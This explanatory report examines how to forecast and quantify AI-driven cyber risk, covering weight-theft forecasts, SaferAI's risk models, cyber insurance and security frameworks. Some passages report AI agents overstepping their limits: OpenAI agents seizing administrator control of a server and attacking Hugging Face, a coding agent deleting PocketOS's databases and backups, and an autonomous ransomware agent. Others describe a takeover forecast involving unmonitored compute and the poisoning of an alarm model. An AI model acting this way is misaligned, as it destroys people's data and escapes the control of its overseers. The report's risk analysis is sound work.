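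AISI's simulated company network provides a rough check of the horizon. It takes a human expert 20 hours, close to Dean's figure of 25 person-hours for December 2026, and the newer Mythos Preview completed it more often than not. However, one undefended network does not represent all hacking tasks. Cybench can no longer rank the leading models because they all pass it. Epoch AI notes that saturated benchmarks helped make GPT-5.5 look about as capable as Mythos Preview, which was much better at writing exploits.

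Judgments of how AI progress compares with the AI 2027 scenario have varied widely. Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on measurable items at roughly 65 percent of the predicted speed. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, thought AI's contribution to its own development was five months ahead of the scenario. They relied on METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. They now expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers during 2027. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of that somewhat below 50 percent.

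The security levels are much harder to check because companies do not publish theirs. In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that security at many laboratories was still closer to that of academic groups or start-ups. This finding fits Dean's level 2 for the end of 2025, but Anthropic had already claimed protection against most attackers, including its own employees.

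Outsiders also cannot tell how many spies work inside AI companies. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reports that in April 2026 senators asked nine companies how many Chinese nationals had privileged access to weights. In NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, says he is 90 percent sure that Chinese spies are inside both, though this is his opinion. *AI #190*, by thezvi, reports that in October OpenAI caught an employee planting a physical listening device. One known case is consistent with Dean's twenty compromised employees, but also with far fewer.

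Dean's forecast for China looks wrong. He expected the country to begin merging its AI companies into one national project around mid-2026 and to guard weights closely. But ten leading Chinese companies launched a total of 16 models in September, according to a count cited by NDTV, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes publishing open-weight models as a deliberate Chinese strategy. A secret project could exist alongside these companies, but Dean forecast that they would be unified.

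The theft is predicted for early 2027, but Chinese companies have already found a way to obtain some of the value of American models without copying their weights. They use *distillation*, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Toner (2026), in testimony to a US Senate committee, cites Anthropic's finding that three Chinese firms used over 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges for distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the three agencies accused six firms in September of distilling models on an industrial scale.

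Dean's scales do not measure distillation or its effect on a developer's lead. A company could reach level 5 for both weights and secrets and still lose much of a model's value to distillation by its own paying customers. The scales also do not cover unauthorised use of a model. In June 2026 the White House restricted Mythos partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access, according to a single unnamed source quoted by Albergotti (2026) in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*.

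There are also more targets than in the scenario. Dean focuses on one leading American company, whose domestic rivals trail by three to nine months in AI 2027. The AI Futures Project now puts the gap between the top American companies at zero to two months, so a thief can choose the least protected of several similar models. If four companies each had an independent 10 percent chance of having their model weights stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be 34 percent.

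Dean also forecast loss of control, giving the best American system about a 1 percent chance of taking over enough computing power to run unmonitored work by December 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents held administrator control of an internal server for more than a week. Whether one server is "enough" is debatable, but his poll had suggested that an AI system would need a horizon of roughly a year to take over its own server. The poll's participants, however, were imagining an SL4 data centre, and OpenAI's test environment was evidently much easier to subvert.

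Some risks appear in neither forecast. thezvi's *AI #197* reports that in early December 2026, US agencies and several large technology companies urged a rapid move to new forms of encryption after recent advances in cryptography. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row is for such events, and a forecaster could have given it a probability without knowing which events would occur.

### A forecast that someone could check

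Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts of general AI progress with results, and finds that people who expected roughly human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks. Checking the benchmark forecasts can therefore help test expectations about human-level AI years before its predicted arrival.

A forecaster of cyber risk would have to specify the event, the deadline, the evidence that settles the question and the probability. For example, a forecaster could estimate the probability that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or a US federal agency will publicly confirm by 31 March 2028 that an outsider copied the complete weights of one of these companies' unreleased models during 2027. The three months after 2027 allow for slow investigations.

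The probability should depend on how fast AI improves. These figures are invented:

| Progress in 2027 | Chance of this pace | Chance of a theft at this pace | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Accelerating | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Runaway | 10% | 50% | 5% |

The total chance of a theft is 20 percent. The forecaster would need to define each pace in advance by a published doubling time, measured on a test that the best models cannot yet saturate.

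Many thefts would remain secret. If the estimated chance of a theft is 20 percent and the public learns of only 30 percent of thefts by the deadline, the question has a 6 percent chance of resolving "yes". A "no" would then lower the estimated chance that a theft took place only to about 15 percent. The forecaster could learn more by adding questions about events that are more common and harder to hide, such as break-ins that companies must report by law, and by scoring the answers every few months.

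## Estimating likelihood and loss when attackers' abilities keep growing

To decide how much to spend on preventing a break-in, a hospital has to combine its likelihood with the loss it would cause. The usual methods assume that both stay roughly constant until the next assessment.

### Risk matrices

The simplest method is the *risk matrix*, a grid with a few bands of likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a priority, such as low, medium or high. Matrices are quick to fill in, and several national and international standards have encouraged their use. But Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found little rigorous research on whether they improve decisions, and showed mathematically that they can give badly wrong priorities.

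Suppose a risk matrix treats a 10 to 50 percent chance per year as medium likelihood, and a loss of $100,000 to $1 million as medium severity. An 11 percent chance of losing $110,000 is medium on both scales, with an expected loss (chance times loss) of $12,100 a year. A 9 percent chance of losing $900,000 gets a lower rating because its likelihood is low, even though its expected loss is $81,000, nearly seven times as much. A 49 percent chance of losing $990,000 gets the same rating as the first risk, even though its expected loss is about 40 times as large.

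Cox calls this last fault range compression. A typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 percent of randomly chosen pairs of risks. Matrices can be "worse than useless" when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe. The hospital's administrator errors and criminal gang fit this pattern well.

Like NIST's wide "moderate" band, a risk matrix does not show growth within a category, so the chance of an attack could rise from 11 to 44 percent and still count as medium.

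*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 problems and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative estimates. Cox advises only caution and a careful explanation of the judgments behind each rating. Cox's advice seems right for a small organisation that would otherwise do no analysis, but a matrix is a poor way to track attackers who are improving.

### Frequency times magnitude

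The best-known quantitative alternative in cybersecurity is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which the risk specialist Jack Jones devised and the standards body The Open Group publishes. Its basic equation is:

Risk = loss event frequency × loss magnitude

Loss event frequency is the number of times a year that an attack or accident causes a loss. Analysts calculate it by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance that each one succeeds. Loss magnitude includes direct costs, such as repairs and lost income, and the costs of other people's reactions, such as fines, lawsuits and departing customers.

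In the hospital example, 0.3 attempts a year with a 10 percent chance of success give 0.03 loss events a year. If each event costs $5 million, the expected loss is $150,000 a year. In practice, a FAIR analyst enters a range for each factor and simulates thousands of possible years, which produces something close to Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve.

An analyst using FAIR has to find the numbers and work out how they change when attackers get better AI. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has tried to link the numbers to attackers' AI capabilities.

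### SaferAI's nine risk models

Developers usually test what an AI system can do and add safeguards when its abilities cross some threshold. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object that this never measures the risk itself, so nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces it. SaferAI's earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had linked one benchmark to one risk factor. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the general method, and another companion paper draws lessons from five safety-critical fields. Murray and colleagues apply the method to nine complete attacks, with attackers graded on RAND's scale:

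| Attacker | Attack | Target |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing to redirect invoice payments | Small and medium firms, regional banks |
| OC2 | Data theft and extortion with purchased passwords | Smaller organisations with valuable data, such as clinics |
| OC2 | Phishing for passwords to sell to other criminals | Small and medium firms |
| OC3 | Flooding a service with traffic | Banks, shops, telecoms companies |
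| OC3 | Ransomware | Firms with revenue of $10–50 million |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Firms with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion |
| OC4 | Sabotage | Regional electricity company |
| OC4 | Sabotage | Electricity company serving several states |
| OC5 | Espionage | Large aerospace and weapons contractor |

For each attack, the expected harm per year is:

R = N × A × P × H

N is the number of attackers, A the number of attempts each makes in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H the harm in dollars from each success.

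To estimate P, Murray and colleagues divide the attack into steps from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the non-profit MITRE. They keep only the steps whose failure would end the attack, and assume that the attacker must complete all of them. In the ransomware attack on smaller firms, a gang without AI has a 60 percent chance of getting in, 50 percent of running its own code, 70 percent of gaining wider permissions, 65 percent of reaching other machines and 80 percent of encrypting the data. The chance of completing all five steps is 11 percent, which falls to 6.4 percent when several easier steps are included.

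Each successful attack costs about $815,000. Recovery makes up $650,000 of this, and the rest is the average ransom, counting the roughly 70 percent of victims who pay nothing. With 10 gangs making 200 attempts each, the total harm is about $102 million a year. As a rough check, Murray and colleagues calculate that each gang member would take in about $210,000 a year before costs, which they find plausible.

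### From benchmark scores to harm

The next step is to estimate how AI changes each factor. Murray and colleagues use two benchmarks as indicators: Cybench and BountyBench, which consists of real software flaws that researchers reported for rewards. An expert assumes that the attackers' AI can solve a particular benchmark task and all easier ones, then estimates factors such as the number of attackers and the chance of completing each step.

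A *Bayesian network* connects these estimates. It is a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which others, with probabilities attached. If B is the benchmark result and s₁ to sₙ are the steps of an attack, the chance of success is:

P = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

Each term is the chance of completing a step, given that the attacker has completed the previous one and has AI of ability B.

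No data directly link benchmark scores to crime, so the estimates rest on expert judgment. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity specialists to join a modified *Delphi study*, and nine agreed. In a Delphi study, experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. With ten factors and five levels of ability, each expert had to make 50 estimates per round. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay within that range.

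The experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers. Some thought AI would bring in new gangs by removing technical obstacles. Others replied that the main obstacle is joining the criminal market, where reputation matters and one ransomware operation asked its partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. The experts also disagreed about whether gangs that could attack more often would want to, since more attacks attract more police attention. Coding benchmarks can't resolve these disagreements because they don't measure criminals' behaviour.

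Because such a study takes weeks or months, the nine experts covered only the ransomware attack on smaller firms. For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five kinds of security specialist, and one human expert reviewed its estimates. They also had Claude estimate the ransomware model to compare its results with the experts'. Its probabilities were within 6 percent of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. The experts expected a much larger increase in total risk than Claude's estimates implied, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

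The last stage is *Monte Carlo sampling*. A program picks an expert at random, draws one value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values, then repeats the process many times. Using one expert at a time keeps related estimates together, for example a pessimist's high estimates of both the number of attackers and their chance of success.

For ransomware attacks on smaller firms, Claude's estimates produced these results:

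| | Without AI | With the best AI of late 2025 | With AI that masters both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per attacker in a year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Harm in a year | $102 million | $103 million | $196 million |
| 90% range for harm | – | $9 million to $1.7 billion | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

The figures in the two AI columns are the most likely values from 100,000 samples, while the $102 million is a simple multiplication, so the first two totals are not strictly comparable. More importantly, the top of the range for the AI of late 2025 is about 200 times the bottom, a much larger difference than the doubling between the last two columns.

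AI from late 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine models, with the largest increase for phishing. In all nine, expected harm was even higher once AI mastered the benchmarks. No single factor explained most of the increase across the models. The ransomware models did not clearly show that AI would let gangs target larger companies.

Expected harm from espionage and from ransomware against large firms fell with the AI of late 2025. Claude attributed this to unreliable AI tools hindering skilled attackers. But Claude had also often replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrower ones, which lowers the average, so at least some of the fall probably comes from the method.

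Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They consider comparisons and directions more useful, and publish the figures so that experts can see exactly where they disagree. It is hard to tell whether the totals are too high or too low. The models leave out improvements in defence and assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI, which would make the totals too high, but Claude's low estimates of quantities would make them too low.

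### Small gains that multiply

The structure of these models is more reliable than their totals. Suppose 20 attackers each make 5 attempts a year on a group of hospitals, 1 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $2 million:

20 × 5 × 0.01 × $2 million = $2 million a year

If AI raises each factor by half, the result is:

30 × 7.5 × 0.015 × $3 million = about $10 million a year

The expected loss is five times as high, although no factor has doubled. A 19 percent rise in every factor would double the expected loss, and an analyst who looked at the factors separately might dismiss each rise as noise.

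The number of attacks can also affect how much harm each one does. *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Satter, 2026) reports that the Israeli security company Sygnia reached its limit in late October when another client reported a breach. If more attacks mean that victims have to wait for help, each attack does more harm. A model that estimates harm separately from the number of attacks leaves out this effect.

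### How quickly an estimate goes out of date

Now suppose, for illustration, that the risk doubles every four months. AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months is for the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete, and losses could grow faster or slower than that. After twelve months, the risk is eight times the January estimate. The total loss over the year is about 3.4 times what it would have been at the January rate, because most of the growth comes late. The hospitals that expected to lose $2 million would lose about $6.7 million on average.

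To keep the estimate from falling short by more than a factor of 1.5 when the doubling time is d, the analyst has to review it after:

t = d × log₂(1.5) = 4 × 0.585 = 2.3 months

If progress is steady, an analyst who knows the doubling time can avoid most of this error by building the growth into the estimate. But if the analyst assumes a doubling time of four months when it is actually three, the estimate will still be off by a factor of two after a year.

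It is much harder to keep up when the doubling time shrinks. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 80 percent as long as the one before, the total time is:

4 + 3.2 + 2.56 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.8) = 20 months

Infinitely many doublings fit into those 20 months, so no fixed review interval works for the whole period. Monthly reviews would keep the error below a factor of 1.5 for nearly a year. But the fifth doubling takes only 1.6 months, and from then on the risk would grow by more than half between reviews.

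Real losses could not keep growing as this series does. A 1 percent chance of success can double only six times without exceeding 100 percent, and victims have only so much money to lose. But the monthly schedule fails after four doublings, when the risk has grown 16-fold, and that could easily happen before these limits apply.

The analyst could instead review the estimate whenever attackers' measured ability rises by a set amount, however long that takes. This works even if progress accelerates, as long as someone can measure the change, revise the estimate and act on it before the next rise.

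### When the benchmark runs out

A review that depends on measured ability needs a benchmark whose scores can still rise as ability grows. Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks that the best AI systems had not yet mastered. Their October 2025 simulations used Claude Sonnet 4.5's 55 percent as the best Cybench score. The leading systems have since saturated Cybench.

Once a benchmark is saturated, a risk model that relies on it gives the same result for every more capable AI system. In the ransomware model, Cybench determines the estimates for moving between machines, encrypting data, collecting a ransom and the cost of recovery. Those estimates cannot rise any further, even if attackers keep improving. If the true risk kept doubling every four months, a frozen estimate would be one-eighth of the true risk after a year, and the benchmark scores would not show the gap.

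Researchers can write harder tests, but someone then has to judge what each new score means for crime. A two-round expert study lasting weeks or months could use up the whole 2.3-month review interval. AI estimators are much faster, so under runaway progress people would have to rely on one AI system to judge the next. But Claude's estimates of total risk differed most from the human experts' at high levels of ability, where there is least experience to check them against.

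Counts of actual incidents have no upper limit. The insurance broker Marsh said its clients reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October 2026, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to CNA's *AI advances coincide with sharp rise in cyber incidents, Marsh data shows*. If that growth were steady, incidents would be doubling about every 4.4 months. But two fortnights are far too little evidence for a trend, and the counts don't include the cost of each incident. They also record attacks only after they happen, so they become less useful as attackers improve faster.

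### Losses with no upper limit

Expected loss has another weakness, which would remain even if the analyst knew the current risk perfectly. Suppose the hospitals face a 10 percent chance each year of losing $1 million, a 1 percent chance of losing $10 million, a 0.1 percent chance of losing $100 million, and so on. Each scenario adds $100,000 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite if the list never ends and otherwise depends on where the analyst cuts it off.

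An estimate of expected loss can depend heavily on the probability assigned to a single extreme scenario. Suppose a government's estimate includes a one-in-10,000 chance each year that AI agents cause $1 trillion of damage. That adds $100 million a year to the expected loss, while a one-in-a-million chance would add only $1 million. The government can't determine from past incidents which probability is right, but its choice could determine whether it spends its budget on defending against ordinary ransomware or on preventing a catastrophe. The loss is even harder to express in dollars if the catastrophe includes large numbers of deaths or a permanent loss of human control.

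Murray and colleagues accept that rare, catastrophic attacks may account for much of the expected harm. Their method relies on experts' estimates of averages, and people find it hard to judge extremes intuitively. The human experts' estimates became more skewed as the assumed AI ability rose, with a long tail of very high losses. They suggest modelling these extremes separately and reporting the chance that harm will exceed a given amount. This prevents one scenario from dominating the total, but someone still has to estimate that chance.

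### Choosing without a reliable estimate

An organisation can still calculate a range of losses for each of the three paces of progress and check whether its decision changes. If offline backups are worth buying at every pace, the hospital doesn't need to know which pace will occur.

In a *stress test*, the analyst assumes that an attack has succeeded and works out whether the organisation would survive it, so there is no need to estimate the probability of attack. A hospital might suppose that all its computers are down for four weeks and check whether it could still treat patients and pay its staff. The weakness is that the analyst has to choose how severe the test should be, and attackers may soon be able to cause more damage than it assumes.

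Decision theorists have also developed rules for *deep uncertainty*, in which people cannot agree on the probabilities. One such rule is to minimise the largest *regret*, the difference between what a choice costs and what the best choice would have cost in the same circumstances. The invented figures below give the total cost of controls and losses in millions of dollars:

| Choice | Steady | Accelerating | Runaway | Largest regret |
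|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present defences | 2 | 10 | 40 | 26 |
| Add offline backups and patch faster | 3 | 6 | 18 | 4 |
| Isolate most systems | 8.5 | 10 | 14 | 6.5 |

A hospital that minimises regret would choose backups and faster patching. If it cared only about the worst case, it would isolate most systems, because that option has the lowest cost in the runaway column, $14 million. Neither rule requires a probability for each pace, but both depend on the losses in the table. If the runaway loss with backups and faster patching were $25 million instead of $18 million, minimising regret would also lead the hospital to isolate most systems. An unlimited loss in that column would dominate these rules just as it dominates the expected loss.

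*Robust decision making*, a method developed at RAND, relies less on any single table. Analysts test a plan against hundreds or thousands of possible futures, find where it fails and revise it. This is probably the most useful of these approaches under accelerating progress, because the plan can include steps to take if the doubling time shortens. Under runaway progress there may be no time to take those steps, and defenders would have to rely on the protections already in place.

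### What cyber insurers do

Insurers have to estimate likelihood and loss even while attackers' abilities are growing, because they have to quote a price. Cyber policies usually run for a year, so an insurer that sells one in January has to cover attacks in December at the January price.

Cyber insurance prices so far give little sign that insurers are alarmed. Marsh recorded price falls of 6 to 7 percent in each of the first three quarters of 2025, according to TechTarget's *What CIOs need to know about cyber risk insurance issues*. *Cyber rates keep falling* (Snape, 2026) reports that US prices were still falling in September 2026, although insurers were paying out a larger share of their premiums in claims. Prices had not begun to rise by October, despite increasingly urgent warnings about Mythos from the head of JPMorgan, according to *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (Sellers,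 2026).

Low cyber insurance prices are weak evidence of low risk, since insurers with plenty of capital are competing for customers. Insurers may also have few relevant claims to learn from. Business Standard's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reports that there is relatively little history of losses caused by AI. The consultancy Deloitte India recommends pricing with live threat data because past records are no longer enough, according to Business Standard's *Cyber insurers need AI-led underwriting to tackle rising attacks* (2026). Live data would let insurers reassess risk more often, but they usually can't raise the price of a one-year policy halfway through.

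Insurers can also limit what they cover. Business Standard found that most cyber insurers are clarifying how their existing policies apply to AI rather than excluding it. One of them, QBE, treats AI as amplifying existing cyber risks rather than as a new kind of risk. By contrast, standard US wording for general liability insurance, which covers injury and property damage, has allowed insurers to exclude harm caused by generative AI since January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*.

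In an interview for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally argues that exclusions are spreading faster than new cover. She has a commercial interest in the subject, since her company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) reports that RAND researchers read insurers' filings and found that most insurers had not declared a position on AI losses. Customers of these insurers may not find out what their policies cover until they make a claim.

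AI agents make such disputes more likely, because cyber policies are usually written with an intruder in mind. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production databases and backups of the company PocketOS. The agent used access the company had given it, so there may have been no break-in for a cyber policy to cover.

Fast attacks can also cause losses that insurance won't cover. Some insurers require customers to install patches within a set time and can refuse claims if they don't, according to TechTarget's *6 things to check in your cyber insurance policy fine print*. A hospital that takes 20 days to test a patch could be both exposed to attack and uninsured if its policy allows only 14 days.

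Insurers worry most about many customers suffering losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $2 million in a year. The expected loss is $20 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer will very rarely have to pay more than 20 claims, which total $40 million. If all the hospitals use the same vulnerable software and AI lets one gang attack them all in a night, the insurer instead has a 1 percent chance of losing $2 billion. The expected loss is the same, but the insurer would need 50 times as much money to pay its claims in a bad year.

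Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI and the law*, see a sign of attackers' growing abilities in a July 2026 report by the security firm Sysdig. Sysdig reported that an AI agent had carried out a complete ransomware attack without human direction, combining more than 600 actions. The agent got in through two common weaknesses, a flaw that already had a patch and passwords nobody had changed. An insurer can afford one such attack but might not be able to afford thousands at once. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an executive at the broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb one $400 million loss but not 10,000 linked claims from an error by one AI provider.

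Some insurers therefore exclude events that affect many customers at once, and others set low limits for AI. A policy that pays up to $5 million for other attacks might pay only up to $500,000 for a claim involving AI. This caps the insurer's loss, but the hospital has to cover any damage above the limit. Artzt and deVadoss point to nuclear power as a precedent. In the 1950s no insurer would accept unlimited liability for a reactor accident, and in 1957 the US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the industry's liability and committed public money to pay part of the compensation.

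## How general security frameworks treat advanced AI

Insurers and large customers often ask an organisation which security framework it follows. A framework is a published list of what an organisation should do about its risks, and following one is easier than designing a risk analysis from scratch. The main frameworks predate today's AI agents, though several standards bodies have since written guidance on AI.

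How well a framework would work for rapidly improving AI depends on what it defines as the system, whether it allows for an AI system being a source of threat, how often it requires a new assessment, and whether it covers AI that improves itself.

### The main frameworks

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (CSF), published in 2024, lists 106 outcomes for an organisation to achieve, such as keeping tested backups of its data. It groups them into six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and lets each organisation choose how to achieve them.

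*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) adds advice on AI to these outcomes in three areas. "Secure" covers protecting an organisation's own AI systems, "Defend" covers using AI for defence, and "Thwart" covers resisting attackers who use AI. Each outcome has a priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational) in each area. Finding weaknesses, for example, has priority 1 in all three. For many outcomes, the advice is simply that "standard cybersecurity practices apply".

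The CSF says what to achieve, while another NIST publication, SP 800-53, is a catalogue of specific controls. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes overlays for five AI use cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
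- using several agents together
- security controls for AI developers

The last is the most relevant to self-improvement, because an AI system that builds its successor would probably do so inside a developer's laboratory. By October 2026, NIST had published a concept paper and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI.

NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) covers risks beyond cybersecurity, including harm to people and the environment. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 27005, which gives guidance on information security risk, and ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. ETSI, a European standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI as a technical specification in 2025 and later turned them into a European Standard, EN 304 223. The US and its allies issued guidance on agentic AI in 2026,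 but it is advice rather than a standard against which an auditor could certify compliance.

| Framework and status | What counts as the system | AI as a threat source | When to reassess | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSF 2.0: final, voluntary | Assets such as "data, hardware, software, systems, facilities, services, people" | Not excluded: "Internal and external threats to the organization" | When "requirements, threats, technology, and organizational mission" change | Not mentioned |
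| Cyber AI Profile: preliminary draft, comments under review | Any systems "using AI capabilities" | Partly: autonomous behaviour belongs "alongside other threats" | "On a more frequent basis", with no interval | Covers models that learn while in use |
| SP 800-53 overlays: in development | AI systems and parts such as "model weights and configuration settings" | Two planned overlays cover agents | SP 800-53 lets the organisation choose the interval | Not among the five use cases |
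| AI RMF: voluntary, under revision in December 2025 | An "engineered or machine-based system" that produces outputs for given objectives | A source of harm, not specifically an attacker | Periodically, as the organisation decides | Not mentioned |
| ISO/IEC 27005: guidance, 2022 edition | Information and whatever supports it | Its sample attackers are human, such as states and criminals | At planned intervals and after significant changes | Not mentioned |
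| ISO/IEC 42001: requirements, 2023, open to certification | AI systems the organisation develops, provides or uses | A source of risk to people and society | At planned intervals and after significant changes | Notes that systems which keep learning need special care |
| ETSI EN 304 223: European Standard | AI models and systems, from design to disposal | Mainly a target of attack | Regularly, with new tests after a major update | Covers updates by developers |

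### Autonomy, timing and learning

None of these definitions would exclude a very capable AI system. Megas and colleagues leave "AI" undefined so that their advice stays useful as the field changes, and their examples range from search engines to AI agents. But an organisation can list only the systems it has. If its AI builds a successor, neither the list nor the assessment covers that successor until somebody notices it and adds it.

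The draft profile goes further on threat sources than NIST's 2012 risk guide, which includes software only as something that fails. Megas and colleagues note that language-model systems can act autonomously and sometimes run arbitrary code, and they advise considering the uncertainties of autonomous behaviour alongside other threats. An analyst could use this provision to list agents like the OpenAI ones that attacked Hugging Face. However, its only example is an AI system that somebody manipulates into running code, and nobody manipulated OpenAI's agents into attacking. The profile also says that a human should be responsible for an AI system's actions, which helps a hospital know whom to call after an incident but doesn't help it estimate how likely the incident is.

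Megas and colleagues advise organisations to review their risk tolerance frequently and update their AI policies more often, which is sensible but vague. Even if the hospital responded by reviewing its defences twice a year instead of once, attackers' abilities would grow 2.8-fold between reviews at a four-month doubling time.

The ISO standards also call for a new assessment after a significant change. This requirement can work at any pace of progress, but only if someone recognises the change. A hospital that has bought no new equipment may not realise that the public release of a better model has changed its risk.

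The draft profile's advice on learning comes closest to the problem of self-improvement. Megas and colleagues describe a model that watches a network for attacks and keeps learning from daily activity. An attacker finds a way to set off its alarm without doing any damage, and repeats it until the model learns to treat the behaviour as a false alarm and stops reporting it. The attacker can then use the same behaviour in a real attack. Megas and colleagues recommend either banning this kind of learning or checking the data the model learns from.

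The watching model improves within a fixed design, in Yampolskiy's terms, and doesn't design anything itself. The profile's tables on governing and identifying risk also cover data poisoning and feedback loops that amplify errors, both of which could affect a chain of successors. They do not discuss a system that builds its own successor, where a fault could affect the design of that successor as well as the system's own decisions.

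### The renaming of AI

On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed its "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems" (COSAiS) "Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems" (COSIS). Its project page now calls the draft profile the *Cyber SI Profile*, although the document itself keeps its old title. Readers of NIST's website could easily think that the agency had shifted its focus to machines far more intelligent than people.

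The new name comes from *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September in which President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Trump objected to the word "artificial" because the technology is "not artificial", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

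The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, renames artificial intelligence without changing what the term covers. Section 3(a) defines Super Intelligence as whatever technologies and systems an existing federal law calls artificial intelligence. Section 2(b) says agencies need not alter earlier regulations, contracts or other historical documents. A simple program that predicts how many patients will miss their appointments can therefore be "Super Intelligence" to a US agency, even though it has nothing to do with the superintelligence that Good and Chalmers discussed.

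The existing law covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives", according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence” And Signals Potential Federal Legislative Changes*. The AI RMF's definition mentions only "objectives", without requiring that a human set them. The difference hardly matters today, but if an AI system chose its successor's objectives, lawyers could argue about whether the successor was AI, or SI, under the federal definition.

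The scope could still change. The order's opening section describes today's systems as the beginning of a new era, and section 3(b) gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition that reflects those abilities. The current definition applies until Congress or the president replaces it.

### Change control for a model that changes every week

The strengths and limits of these frameworks are easier to see in a single control. SP 800-53 asks an organisation to keep an approved *baseline*, a record of how a system is set up, and to control every change to it. The steps are:

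1. Record the approved version.
2. Work out how a proposed change would affect security.
3. Have a responsible person accept or reject the change.
4. Install the accepted version, keep the old one, and check that the running system matches the record.

Suppose the hospital uses a model to decide which security alarms its staff should see. Every week a group of AI agents collects and labels recent alarms, trains a new version of the model and proposes it as a replacement.

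Steps 1 and 4 work much as they do for ordinary software. The hospital can compute a digital fingerprint of the approved weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the fingerprint of the running model. This check is fast enough for daily versions as well as yearly ones. The hospital can also deny the training agents permission to install anything. If a new version causes problems, staff can restore the old one, provided they have kept a validated copy with its training data and settings, as Megas and colleagues recommend.

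Step 2 needs more adaptation. A reviewer can read ten changed lines of ordinary code, but retraining may change nearly every number in a model, and the reviewer would learn almost nothing from reading them. Megas and colleagues warn that predicting the effect of a change can be impossible without making the change and testing the result. The hospital therefore has to let the agents train the new version in isolation, then test it before deciding.

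The hospital's baseline should also record the versions, instructions and permissions of the agents that label the alarms, because those agents affect what the model learns. If a supplier updates one of them, the alarm system has changed even if nobody has touched the alarm model.

The choice of comparison matters as well. Suppose the approved model misses 5 percent of attacks, and the hospital accepts a new version if its miss rate is no more than 2 percent higher than the previous version's, meaning 5.1 percent instead of 5. Each change looks trivial. But if every version uses the full allowance, after 52 weeks the miss rate is:

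5% × 1.02⁵² = 14%

The hospital can prevent this drift by comparing every version with the original baseline as well as with last week's model, using a large enough test. A model that misses 5 percent of attacks will miss about 50 in a test of 1,000 simulated attacks, and chance will typically move that number by about seven either way. A test of this size could not reliably detect a rise from 5 to 5.1 percent, although it would detect a rise to 14 percent.

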